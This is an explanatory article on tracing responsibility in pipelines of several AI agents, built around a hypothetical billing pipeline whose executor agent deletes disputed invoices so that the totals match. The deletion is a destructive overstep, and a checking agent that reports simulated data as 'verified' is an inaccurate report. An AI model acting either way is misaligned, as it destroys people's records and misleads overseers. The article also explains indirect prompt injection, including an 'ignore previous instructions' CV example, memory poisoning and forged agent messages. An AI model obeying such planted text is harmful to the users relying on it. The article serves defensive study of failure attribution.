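# Who originated a harmful plan and who passed it on: tracing responsibility in pipelines of several AI models

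## How several models share one task, and how a harmful plan enters

A pipeline is a set of AI models and tools in which the output of one becomes the input of another. Companies build pipelines for work that is too long or too varied for a single model. For example, one model might read documents, another write a plan and a third carry it out. If a run of the pipeline does harm, the model that acted may only have carried out a plan that came from somewhere else. Tracing the plan to its source is a task for failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed or harmful run.

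The models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. A developer turns a model into an agent by giving it written instructions that define its role, and usually tools to search files, send email or change a database, for example. Two agents may run on different models or on the same one. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, cites an early system called CAMEL, in which a single model plays both the user and the assistant. Agents that share a model differ mostly because of their instructions.

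### Orchestrators, sub-agents and traces

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an arrangement in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, works this way. Its main agent writes and edits code and sends out sub-agents to search large collections of files. Each sub-agent works from its own separate body of text and returns only a summary of its findings, so the orchestrator acts without having read the original material. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

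Other designs pair an agent that produces work with one that checks it and sends it back with comments. Some have no orchestrator, and their agents may post messages to a common channel or read and write a shared memory, typically a database or a set of files. Text can stay in a shared memory for a long time before another agent reads it.

A step is one turn by one agent, which can be a message, a decision or a tool call. A trace is the ordered record of a run's steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected traces of failed runs by placing software between the agents and their models to copy every request and reply. For each step *t*, they store which agent acted, everything that agent received (*x<sub>t</sub>*) and produced (*y<sub>t</sub>*), and the logs of any tools it used. They also store the task, the agents' instructions and the design of the system.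 A full trace includes both inputs and outputs, but many traces include only the outputs.

### A billing run that deletes invoices

An imaginary billing department has to close its accounts every month, which it can do only when the invoices on file add up to the total in the ledger. Customers dispute the charges on some of the invoices. The department uses four agents, all running on the same model, which it rents from an AI company. The reader summarizes emails, contracts and notes. The planner turns the summary into a list of actions. The reviewer checks the list, may edit it, and approves it. The executor carries out the list by calling tools, and only it can change the billing database. The order is fixed, so an ordinary script acts as the orchestrator, passing each output to the next agent. All four agents can also write to a file of shared notes, which carries over from month to month.

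The staff ask for the totals to match by morning, and the executor makes them match by deleting the disputed invoices. The customers' complaints concern records that no longer exist, and the department has lost its evidence of money that some of those customers may still owe.

The deletion could have entered the run in several ways. The planner may have invented it. The request was for matching totals, and the reader's summary correctly attributed the gap to the disputed invoices, so deleting them would close it. Nothing the planner received mentioned deletion.

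Or the reader may have found it in a document and copied it into the summary. The document could be innocent, such as an old memo telling staff to delete disputed test entries before closing. It could also contain a prompt injection, an instruction someone has hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model acts on it. This is an indirect injection, since the attacker never has access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

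The weakness arises because a language model takes in commands and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two strictly apart. David C therefore describes such a model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, whose powers an outsider can misuse, and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners have put prompt injection at the top of a well-known list of language-model risks three years running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few. In the billing pipeline, the reader sees the outsider's text but cannot delete anything, while the executor can delete invoices but never sees the document. This split would be a safeguard if the models did not pass the outsider's text along the pipeline.

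The reviewer is a third possible source of the harmful plan. It receives a harmless plan and, while tidying it, adds a line that deletes the disputed invoices. If the trace keeps only the final version, the line will look like the planner's work. The reviewer can also supply the idea without editing the plan, by rejecting a first draft with the comment that the totals will never match while those invoices are on file. The planner then writes the deletion itself. To trace the idea back to the reviewer, an investigator needs the rejected draft and the comment. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that current traces rarely mark retries, approvals and handoffs as distinct phases of a run.

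The last possibility is that no single step was harmful by itself. Suppose the planner writes "move disputed invoices to the holding folder", a sensible and reversible way to keep them out of this month's total. The reviewer then adds a routine clean-up line, "empty the holding folder at the end of the run". Either line alone would have been harmless, but together they delete the disputed invoices. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes this as a general property of such systems, in which agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe together, with responsibility spread over their roles and the files they share.

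| How the deletion got in | Reader | Planner | Reviewer | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner invented it | Summarises correctly | Originates | Approves | Deletes |
| A document contained it | Copies it into the summary | Rewords it as an action | Approves | Deletes |
| The reviewer added it | Summarises correctly | Writes a harmless plan | Originates | Deletes |
| Harmless parts combined | Summarises correctly | Moves invoices to a folder | Adds a line emptying the folder | Deletes |

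A harmful plan can also enter through an agent's memory or through forged messages between agents. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks, includes both among the dangers of agent systems. Poisoning an agent's memory can alter its behaviour long afterwards, so a line added to the billing department's shared notes in March might do its damage in June. A forged message might appear to come from the planner when an intruder sent it.

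### Originating, relaying and carrying out

The originator is the step, and the agent acting at it, where the plan appears in the output *y<sub>t</sub>* but not in the inputs *x<sub>t</sub>*. If the plan came from an outside source (a user, a web page, a file or a tool result), no agent originated it, as in the second row of the table.

A relay is a step that receives a plan and passes it on. The simplest relay keeps the wording unchanged, as when the reader pastes a sentence from the memo into its summary. But if the memo says that disputed entries "should not be on file at closing" and the planner writes "delete disputed invoices", the planner has passed on an aim but chosen the method that did the damage. People may reasonably disagree about whether that planner relayed a plan or originated one.

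The reviewer's approval authorizes a plan without changing its content, since the executor acts only on plans the reviewer has approved. The reviewer's instructions determine how effective this check is. Anthropic notes that a checking agent asked to see whether the work is good, but given no further criteria, will rubber-stamp it. The executor then turns a line of text into a change in the database.

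The executor's column in the table is the same in every row. Whatever happened upstream, the trace ends with the executor calling the delete tool, with a time and a list of invoice numbers. This makes the last actor easy to blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the final step, where a failure becomes observable, from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure. These can be the same step. An executor that receives a harmless plan and deletes the invoices anyway is the originator, but an investigator can establish that only by comparing the plan it received with the call it made.

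Incomplete records shift blame further towards the agents at the end of the chain. Nian and colleagues describe a log in which one agent hands a task to another, which then uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent began the task. Investigators may also lack the agents' inputs, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for what software should record about agents, makes recording input messages optional. A system can therefore follow the standard and still leave no way to tell which agent originated a plan and which passed it on.

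The executor may still share the blame. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for failure attribution, instructs the model that judges a failed run not to blame agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed. Whether this exception applies to the billing executor depends on what it could see. It bears more responsibility if it deleted invoices whose records showed open complaints than if it emptied a folder whose contents it had no reason to inspect.

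### Agent, model and company

Saying "the planner did it" identifies an agent, which is different from identifying a model or a company. All four agents in the billing pipeline run on one model, so naming the model would give the same answer for every row of the table, including the row where the plan came from a document. That answer would not help the department decide which instructions to rewrite.

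*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the layers more finely. A model is the trained artefact, chiefly its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave quite differently. An agent is a particular configuration of instructions, tools and credentials. The running instance is the layer below the agent, and there may be thousands of instances at once. The authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent is separate from all of these. In practice, records often fail to distinguish the layers. The paper reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having identities of their own, and that 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If the billing agents share one key, the database's log will show that the key was used to delete the invoices, but not which agent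 used it.

It is still useful to know which model the planner runs on. If the planner invented the deletion, other planners on the same model may do the same, and the company that trained the model would want to know. But one bad plan is not enough to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the department's instructions to it.

"The company" is also ambiguous, since at least two companies are involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes the vendor that hosts a model from the operator that builds an agent on it. The vendor sees the calls to its model and the account behind them, but not what the agent does in the outside world. An investigating authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can watch the agent act but can't see the calls or the account. "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face" is a fair short description of a 2026 attack on a site that hosts AI models,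 but it identifies a company and not which agent originated the plan.

The problem grows when several vendors are involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents running on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that authorised the routing. The paper distinguishes tying each action to a human who can answer for it from telling the agents themselves apart. An investigator might easily find the household's account but still not know which agent chose the contractor's network.

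### Repair, containment and holding someone to account

Which of these answers matters depends on how the overseer wants to use it. Chen and colleagues treat failure attribution as a developer's task, done to repair the system. For that purpose, the agent and the step matter, and the best place for a fix may not be where the plan began. If the plan to delete came from a document, the department can stop the reader from passing on instructions, or require a person's consent before the executor deletes anything, because it cannot rewrite every document it will receive.

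Containment is more urgent and requires less information. The department wants to prevent a second deletion tonight, and it can do that by taking the delete tool away from the executor, without knowing who originated the plan. It still needs to find the source soon afterwards, because a planted document may also be in other teams' folders, and a poisoned line in the shared notes will still be there next month when a repaired planner reads it again.

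Holding someone to account means tracing responsibility from the agents to people and organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the investigator's task as finding which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) follows the chain from the developer through the operator, the user, the agent and its tools to the final action, and finds that no link is obviously responsible. It adds that attackers can design their attacks to keep responsibility unclear. The last human may be blamed as readily as the last agent. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who absorbs the liability for a failure they could not have prevented. A clerk who clicked "approve" on a forty-line plan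 at the end of the day would be in that position.

Nian and colleagues split the inquiry into what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. The billing department can answer the first question from the database alone. The second depends on whether the department had a rule against deleting disputed invoices. Answering the third requires a trace that also covers the steps before the executor acted. If a customer sues, the department will also have to show that nobody has altered the trace.

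## What counts as the origin: competing definitions of cause and responsibility

Suppose the billing department has a full trace of the run that deleted its invoices. It shows that the reader summarized the documents correctly, the planner invented the deletion, the reviewer approved it and the executor carried it out. Even with these facts settled, which step is at fault depends on which researchers' definition is used. Under one definition the planner is at fault, under two others the reviewer is, and under a fourth they share the fault.

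To illustrate the disagreement with numbers, suppose the department can re-run the pipeline from any step, as often as it likes. The reader writes the same summary every time. The planner proposes the deletion in 30% of re-runs and something harmless in the rest. The reviewer approves a proposed deletion 80% of the time, and the executor always carries out the approved plan. A run from the start therefore ends in deletion with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

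### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that several later studies have adopted. They write τ for the whole run, and set *Z*(τ) to 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. They then take a mistake by agent *i* at step *t* and replace it with a correct action. The steps before *t* stay as they were, and the steps after *t* change to fit the correction. If the corrected run, τ<sup>(*i,t*)</sup>, succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error:

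Δ<sub>*i,t*</sub>(τ) = 1 if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sup>(*i,t*)</sup>) = 0, and otherwise 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest, meaning the one with the smallest *t*.

In the billing run, a harmless plan, a rejection by the reviewer, or a refusal by the executor would each have saved the invoices. The planner acted first, so the rule names the planner, which is also the originator. *DCFA* (2026), a more recent method for failure attribution, keeps this definition on the grounds that the decisive error is the most useful place to make a repair.

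To apply the rule, someone has to decide which steps were mistakes, and that depends on how they think the task should have gone. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts their starting with code, so the two blame different steps. In the paper's data, experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper therefore replaces the single answer with a set of pairs, {(*t<sub>k</sub>*, *r<sub>k</sub>*)}, each containing a step and a reason for blaming it. A developer can use this set to look for things to fix, but it doesn't settle where the plan came from.

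The rule can also assign the error to a relay. It applies only to the agents' steps, so if the deletion came from a planted document, the earliest decisive error can't be the document itself and is instead the step where the reader agent copied the instruction into its summary.

### The last chance to stop the plan

Chen and colleagues look instead for the moment when the run could no longer succeed. They write 𝒯<sub>≤*t*</sub> for the trace up to step *t*, *C*(𝒯<sub>≤*t*</sub>) for all the feasible ways it could continue, and Ω for the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure (the reverse of *Z*). The failure step is the earliest one after which every continuation fails:

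*t*<sup>∗</sup> = min { *t* : Ω(𝒯<sub>≤*t*</sub> followed by 𝒯′) = 0 for every 𝒯′ in *C*(𝒯<sub>≤*t*</sub>) }.

After the planner's step, the billing run can still end without a deletion, because the reviewer rejects a fifth of such plans. The reviewer's approval is the failure step, since the executor always complies with it and every continuation then ends in deletion.

Chen and colleagues explain the definition in terms of duty. If one agent makes up a fact and a later agent has the explicit job of catching such errors, the run remains recoverable until the checker misses the error, so the checker is at fault. But the formula contains no term for duty, so it can assign fault differently. Suppose the reviewer's instructions covered only the layout of the plan, but it rejected some deletions anyway. Under the duty principle, the planner would be at fault, while the formula would still select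 the reviewer's step.

The formula is also sensitive to small probabilities. If the executor refused one deletion in a thousand, a continuation that avoids the failure would still be feasible after the approval, so the failure step would move to the executor. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so small chances like this are common. Anyone applying the formula needs to decide how unlikely a continuation must be before it no longer counts as feasible.

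Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reaches a similar answer through experiments. Shah resamples a step, which means letting the same model decide again from the same inputs, and then lets the rest of the run proceed afresh. Since the actual run ended in harm, the effect of step *k* is

*e<sub>k</sub>* = 1 − P(harm after resampling step *k*).

Resampling the planner lowers harm from 1 to 0.24, an effect of 0.76. Resampling the reviewer keeps the planner's proposal in place, so harm falls only to 0.80, an effect of 0.20. Resampling the executor changes nothing, since it always complies.

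It might seem natural to blame the step with the largest effect. The reader shows why this fails. Its summary is the same every time, yet resampling the reader makes the planner and the reviewer decide again too, so harm drops to 0.24 and the reader gets the same effect as the planner. Shah's solution is to take the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, called the point of commitment:

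*k*<sup>∗</sup> = max { *k* : the confidence interval for *e<sub>k</sub>* excludes 0 }.

In the billing run, the last open decision is the reviewer's. Shah illustrates the rule with a single customer-support agent that reads an injected message, decides to give a refund and issues it one step later. The rule works well there because it identifies the decision to refund rather than the mechanical call that issues it. But in a pipeline with a checker, the last open decision will often be the checker's.

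If the reviewer approved everything, its effect would be 0 and the rule would assign blame to the planner. The rule therefore assigns blame to a reviewer that catches a fifth of the bad plans but not to one that catches none. Chen and colleagues' formula has the same defect, although their duty principle does not.

### Splitting the blame

The Shapley value avoids having to choose one step. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair rule for doing so. Let *N* be the set of *n* steps, and let *v*(*S*) be the probability of harm when the steps in *S* stay as they were in the actual run and all the others decide again. With *s* for the number of steps in *S*, the share of step *i* is

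φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*}</sub> [ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

This method fixes the steps one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much fixing each step raises the probability of harm.

In the billing run, harm has probability 0.24 with nothing fixed. Fixing only the planner's proposal raises it to 0.80, fixing only the reviewer's approval raises it to 0.30, and fixing both makes harm certain. The planner adds 0.56 if its proposal is fixed first and 0.70 if it is fixed after the reviewer's approval, an average of 0.63. The reviewer adds 0.06 if its approval is fixed first and 0.20 if it is fixed second, an average of 0.13. The reader and the executor add nothing.

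| Agent | Harm after resampling | Effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Planner | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Reviewer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Executor | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The shares sum to 0.76, which is exactly how much more harmful the actual run was than a fresh one. The effects need not sum to this difference, and the planner's and reviewer's effects alone add up to 0.96.

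The executor's share is zero in the calculation above because that calculation holds its compliance fixed, so that it deletes invoices only if the plan says to. One could instead hold the deletion itself fixed, so that the tool call happens whatever the plan says. The executor's share is then 0.40, the planner's 0.30 and the reviewer's 0.05. Shah's wording, in which steps are "held at their factual actions", fits this second version better. Because the choice determines whether the planner or the executor has the largest share, a Shapley share means little unless the investigator also reports what was held fixed.

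*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a related difficulty. Agents build on each other's messages in sequence, so each agent's contribution depends on the workflow around it. For example, an approval is hard to interpret if there is no proposal to approve.

The Shapley value works best when harm requires two steps together, where a rule that must name one step would miss half of the explanation. In one version of the billing case, the planner moves the disputed invoices to a holding folder and the reviewer adds a line emptying that folder. Suppose each line appears in 30% of re-runs, independently of the other. A new run then causes harm with probability 0.09, and the Shapley value divides the remaining 0.91 equally, giving each agent 0.455. Shah tested the method on an artificial run with this structure, and the method recovered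 shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

### When the reviewer would have done it anyway

Now change one fact. The actual run is as before, but re-runs show that when the planner writes a harmless plan, the reviewer adds the deletion itself 90% of the time. Resampling the planner now leaves harm at

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87.

By this measure, the planner's effect has dropped from 0.76 to 0.13, below the reviewer's 0.20, even though the planner wrote the plan that destroyed the invoices.

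The Shapley value does no better. Holding the planner's proposal fixed gives a harm of 0.80, less than the 0.87 of a fresh run, because the reviewer sometimes rejects the planner's deletions. Holding fixed the reviewer's approval of such deletions, but not its habit of adding them, gives 0.93. The planner lowers harm by 0.07 when it is fixed first and raises it by 0.07 when it is fixed second, so its share is zero and the reviewer gets the whole 0.13.

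Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error is still the planner's, but only because they assume that the correction also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness", which removes the reviewer's addition. If the reviewer's behavior were left unchanged, correcting the planner would fail to save the invoices nine times out of ten, and the earliest decisive error would usually be the reviewer's.

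Philosophers call this pattern preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as two routes to an outcome, each of which might have been enough, where only one gets to operate. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which an action counts as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails the test, since the bottle would have shattered anyway, yet nearly everyone would say she broke it.

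Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases. They describe a situation by a set of variables and by equations stating how each variable depends on the others. Background conditions outside the equations form the context. An event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: both *X* = *x* and φ actually happened.
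- AC2: φ depends on *X* in some permitted variation of the situation. That is, (a) there is a set *W* of other variables such that changing *X*, with *W* set to certain values, prevents φ. And (b) with *X* back at *x*, φ still happens even if any of the *W* variables keep those values and any of the remaining variables take their actual values.
- AC3: *X* contains nothing unnecessary. This prevents "throwing a rock and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a broken bottle.

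Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the second condition. Under the modified version, an investigator may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. If *M* is the model, *u* the context and *w* the actual values of *W*, the condition is that for some alternative value *x*′,

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.

This means that, in this model and context, setting *X* to *x*′ while holding *W* at *w* makes φ false. If *W* is empty, the condition is the ordinary but-for test.

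In the billing case, *P* is 1 if the planner proposes deleting the invoices, and *B* is 1 if the reviewer inserts the deletion. Suppose the reviewer would approve the planner's deletion and would insert one if the planner didn't propose it, so *B* is 1 whenever *P* is 0. The invoices are deleted if either *P* or *B* is 1. In the actual run, *P* was 1 and *B* was 0. If *P* had been 0, *B* would have been 1 and the invoices would still have been deleted. But if *P* is changed to 0 while *B* is held at its actual value of 0, the invoices are not deleted, so the planner's proposal is an actual cause. The reviewer's readiness to insert the deletion is not an actual cause, because removing it makes no difference, whichever other variables are held fixed.

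This is the right answer, and it depends on *B* being in the model. With only the two throws as variables, Suzy and Billy come out as equal causes. Halpern and Pearl conclude that the model needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. They compare it to evidence in court that a bullet entered from the left, where one suspect was standing, and not from the right. In the pipeline, the evidence is the plan as the reviewer received it. If the log holds only the final plan, no causal theory can recover the value of *B* from it.

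The definition also counts several actions as causes. The reviewer's approval passes the but-for test, since the invoices would have survived without it. So does the executor's tool call, if the causal model allows the executor to refuse. Halpern and Pearl's account can rule out a preempted backup as a cause, but it doesn't distinguish the agent that wrote a plan from those that relayed it.

Holding variables fixed can also mislead when agents react to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*,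 object that definitions of this kind don't fully account for the conditions under which an agent chooses its action. Their alternative tracks the information each agent acts on and how its behaviour depends on that information. They tested the older definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, and found frequent violations of the requirements they propose. When they corrected for these violations, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to assign responsibility.

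Such reactions are common in pipelines. A reviewer might order a backup, and the planner might then propose a deletion only because the backup exists. Holding the deletion fixed would give the reviewer credit for saving records that nobody would otherwise have touched. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed further definitions, and Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one is right. The test of a definition is whether it gives sensible answers in the cases that matter.

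### Two planners with the same idea

In overdetermination, both routes to the outcome operate, whereas preemption leaves one unused. Suppose the department runs two planners separately on the same summary, both propose the deletion, and the reviewer approves a combined list. Neither proposal passes the but-for test, because the other would have been enough on its own.

Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, each proposal is a cause of the deletion, because the deletion would depend on either planner if the other were silent. Halpern's later version does not allow this hypothetical, because the other planner was not in fact silent. Under that version, the two proposals together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

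Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of changes to the rest of the situation that would make the outcome depend on that agent. An action that isn't a cause gets 0. With two planners, one change is enough, namely silencing the other planner, so *k* = 1 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In their own example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the six winning votes would have been critical already, with a degree of 1.

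These degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. In the holding-folder case, the harm depends on both the planner's line and the reviewer's, so each agent has a degree of 1 and the two sum to 2. For one run with fixed actions, the Shapley value gives each agent one half, both in the folder case and in the case with two planners. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore distinguishes harm that needed both agents from harm that either could have done alone, while the equal Shapley shares do not.

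The degree can also depend on how the investigator models the case. In the preemption case, if we hold the reviewer's insertion at its actual value, the harm depends on the planner without any other change, so *k* = 0 and the planner's degree is 1. This imagines the reviewer leaving a harmless plan alone, which it almost never does, so an investigator might exclude that situation from the model. We must then change the reviewer's habit before the harm depends on the planner, so *k* = 1 and the planner's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two answers for Suzy's throw.

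*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) applies these definitions to teams of agents whose plans fail, and proves that the degrees can be computed efficiently for many such plans. Degrees of responsibility can mislead someone tracing a plan to its source, though, because each agent's degree shrinks as more agents propose the same plan. If ten planners had all proposed the deletion, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10, even though each had invented it.

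### Who had the idea, and who should have stopped it

Halpern and Pearl discuss the philosopher Ned Hall's suggestion that there are two concepts of causation: production, in which one event helps to bring about another, and dependence, in which the second event would not have happened without the first. They think a single definition can serve for both. The distinction is still useful for a pipeline, because originating a plan is an example of production and failing to stop it is an example of dependence.

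The four ways the deletion could have entered the billing run test these definitions. The table below assumes, as before, that the reviewer sometimes rejects a deletion and the executor always complies.

| How the deletion got in | Where the plan began | Earliest decisive error | Last chance to stop it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner invented it | Planner | Planner | Reviewer | Mostly planner |
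| A document contained it | Document | Reader | Reviewer | Split among agents that might have dropped it |
| The reviewer added it | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Harmless parts combined | No single step | Reviewer | Reviewer | Half planner, half reviewer |

The fourth column covers both Chen and colleagues' formula and Shah's latest-step rule. The entry is the reviewer in every row, just as the executor carries out the deletion in every row. Because this answer is the same however the plan entered the pipeline, it can't identify where the plan came from, though it does identify where the pipeline's last effective check failed.

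The earliest decisive error is the definition closest to origination. It identifies the originator correctly when an agent invented the plan, but not when the plan came from a document. In the last row, the earliest decisive error is the reviewer's, because moving invoices to a folder was reasonable when the planner did it, although a stricter judge might call that a mistake too.

These rules all depend on how the outcome would change, so none of them defines origination. Origination depends only on whether a plan *p* was new at a step (*p* ∈ *y<sub>t</sub>* and *p* ∉ *x<sub>t</sub>*), so finding the originator requires no re-runs. The presence of nine other planners, or of a reviewer that would have had the same idea, doesn't change who originated the plan. A harmful plan that the reviewer blocked still has an originator, although it did no damage. The hard part is deciding whether two pieces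 of text express the same plan, as with the memo that the planner reworded. Comparing text also can't show that a plan did the damage. If the reviewer had struck out the planner's deletion and written its own, both agents would have originated a deletion, and we would need Halpern and Pearl's test to establish that only the reviewer's led to the loss.

Failure to stop a plan calls for a different test, as Halpern and Pearl's discussion of omissions shows. If a doctor forgets to treat Billy on Monday and Billy is still ill on Tuesday, the omission is a cause of his continued illness. But if the hospital has a hundred doctors and the model includes them all, the inaction of the other ninety-nine is also a cause. Halpern and Pearl leave them out because the hospital had assigned only one doctor to Billy. The assignment therefore affects which omissions count as causes by determining which variables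 the model includes. Assigned duties matter in the same way in the billing run, where the executor could have refused, and perhaps so could a clerk who happened to be online. The reviewer stands out because checking plans was its job, which is the point of Chen and colleagues' duty principle.

A duty to stop harm means little without the ability to do so. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, build ability into the Shapley value. They start from a legal test known as NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, also compares with the structural-equations approach. An agent bears responsibility if it belongs to some group whose behaviour guarantees the outcome, and the group without it does not. To measure how much, Mu and Najib keep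 the Shapley formula but change *v*. When a group *A* behaves as it actually did, all the other agents now do whatever makes harm least likely:

*v*(*A*) = min over the other agents' strategies of P(harm).

In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. A crash is certain if neither brakes. Its probability is 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both do. The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These sum to 0.88, the amount by which the crash probability would have fallen if both had braked. Although both cars did the same thing, the first is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping.

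Applied to the billing run, this gives a very different division from Shah's. If we leave out the reader and assume that the planner, the reviewer and the executor could each have prevented the deletion with certainty, each gets 1/3, because all three had to go along with it. If the executor has no way to refuse, its share drops to 0 and the other two get 1/2 each. If the reviewer would also have missed the harmful line 40% of the time even at its best, perhaps because the plan was very long, its share falls to 0.3 and the planner's rises to 0.7. These figures measure the power to prevent harm, regardless of who thought of deleting the invoices. A department needs to know this if it is asking which of its checks should have worked.

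An agent may also have had the power to prevent harm without any reason to use it. Chockler and Halpern use the word "blame" for a measure that takes this into account. They list the situations an agent considered possible before it acted, and average its degree of responsibility over them, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was:

degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation.

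"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the executor in the holding-folder case thought there was a 5% chance that the folder contained disputed invoices. Its degree of responsibility for the loss is 1, since the invoices would have survived if it had not emptied the folder, but its degree of blame is 0.05. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have known. For example, a doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure may not be excused for not knowing it. Suppose the executor's instructions told it to list a folder's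 contents before emptying it, and the list would have shown the disputed invoices. A fair calculation would then use what the executor would have learned, and its degree of blame would be close to 1.

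## How errors and harmful content travel between agents

In the billing case, the deletion passes through three handoffs before the executor acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how far faults travel in practice, using 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures.

A separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude coded each run. It read the whole run and filled in 38 fields, following a written protocol that the researchers had revised after a pilot on 20 runs. The instance had to cite a specific step or line of the trace for each event it located, and it recorded the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

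Wang and colleagues have no figures on whether human coders would agree with Claude, but people had already marked a decisive step in each of the 88 Who&When runs, which allows a partial check. Claude placed the origin at that step in 40 runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption that the marked step only acted on.

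### How far a fault travels

The typical fault entered early, 18% of the way through the run. It then went through a median of 5 recorded hops (range 2 to 8), or points where an agent reused the faulty material, before the failure showed. Most often, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another in a message, and this led to an action. The billing deletion involved fairly few hops by comparison.

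In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

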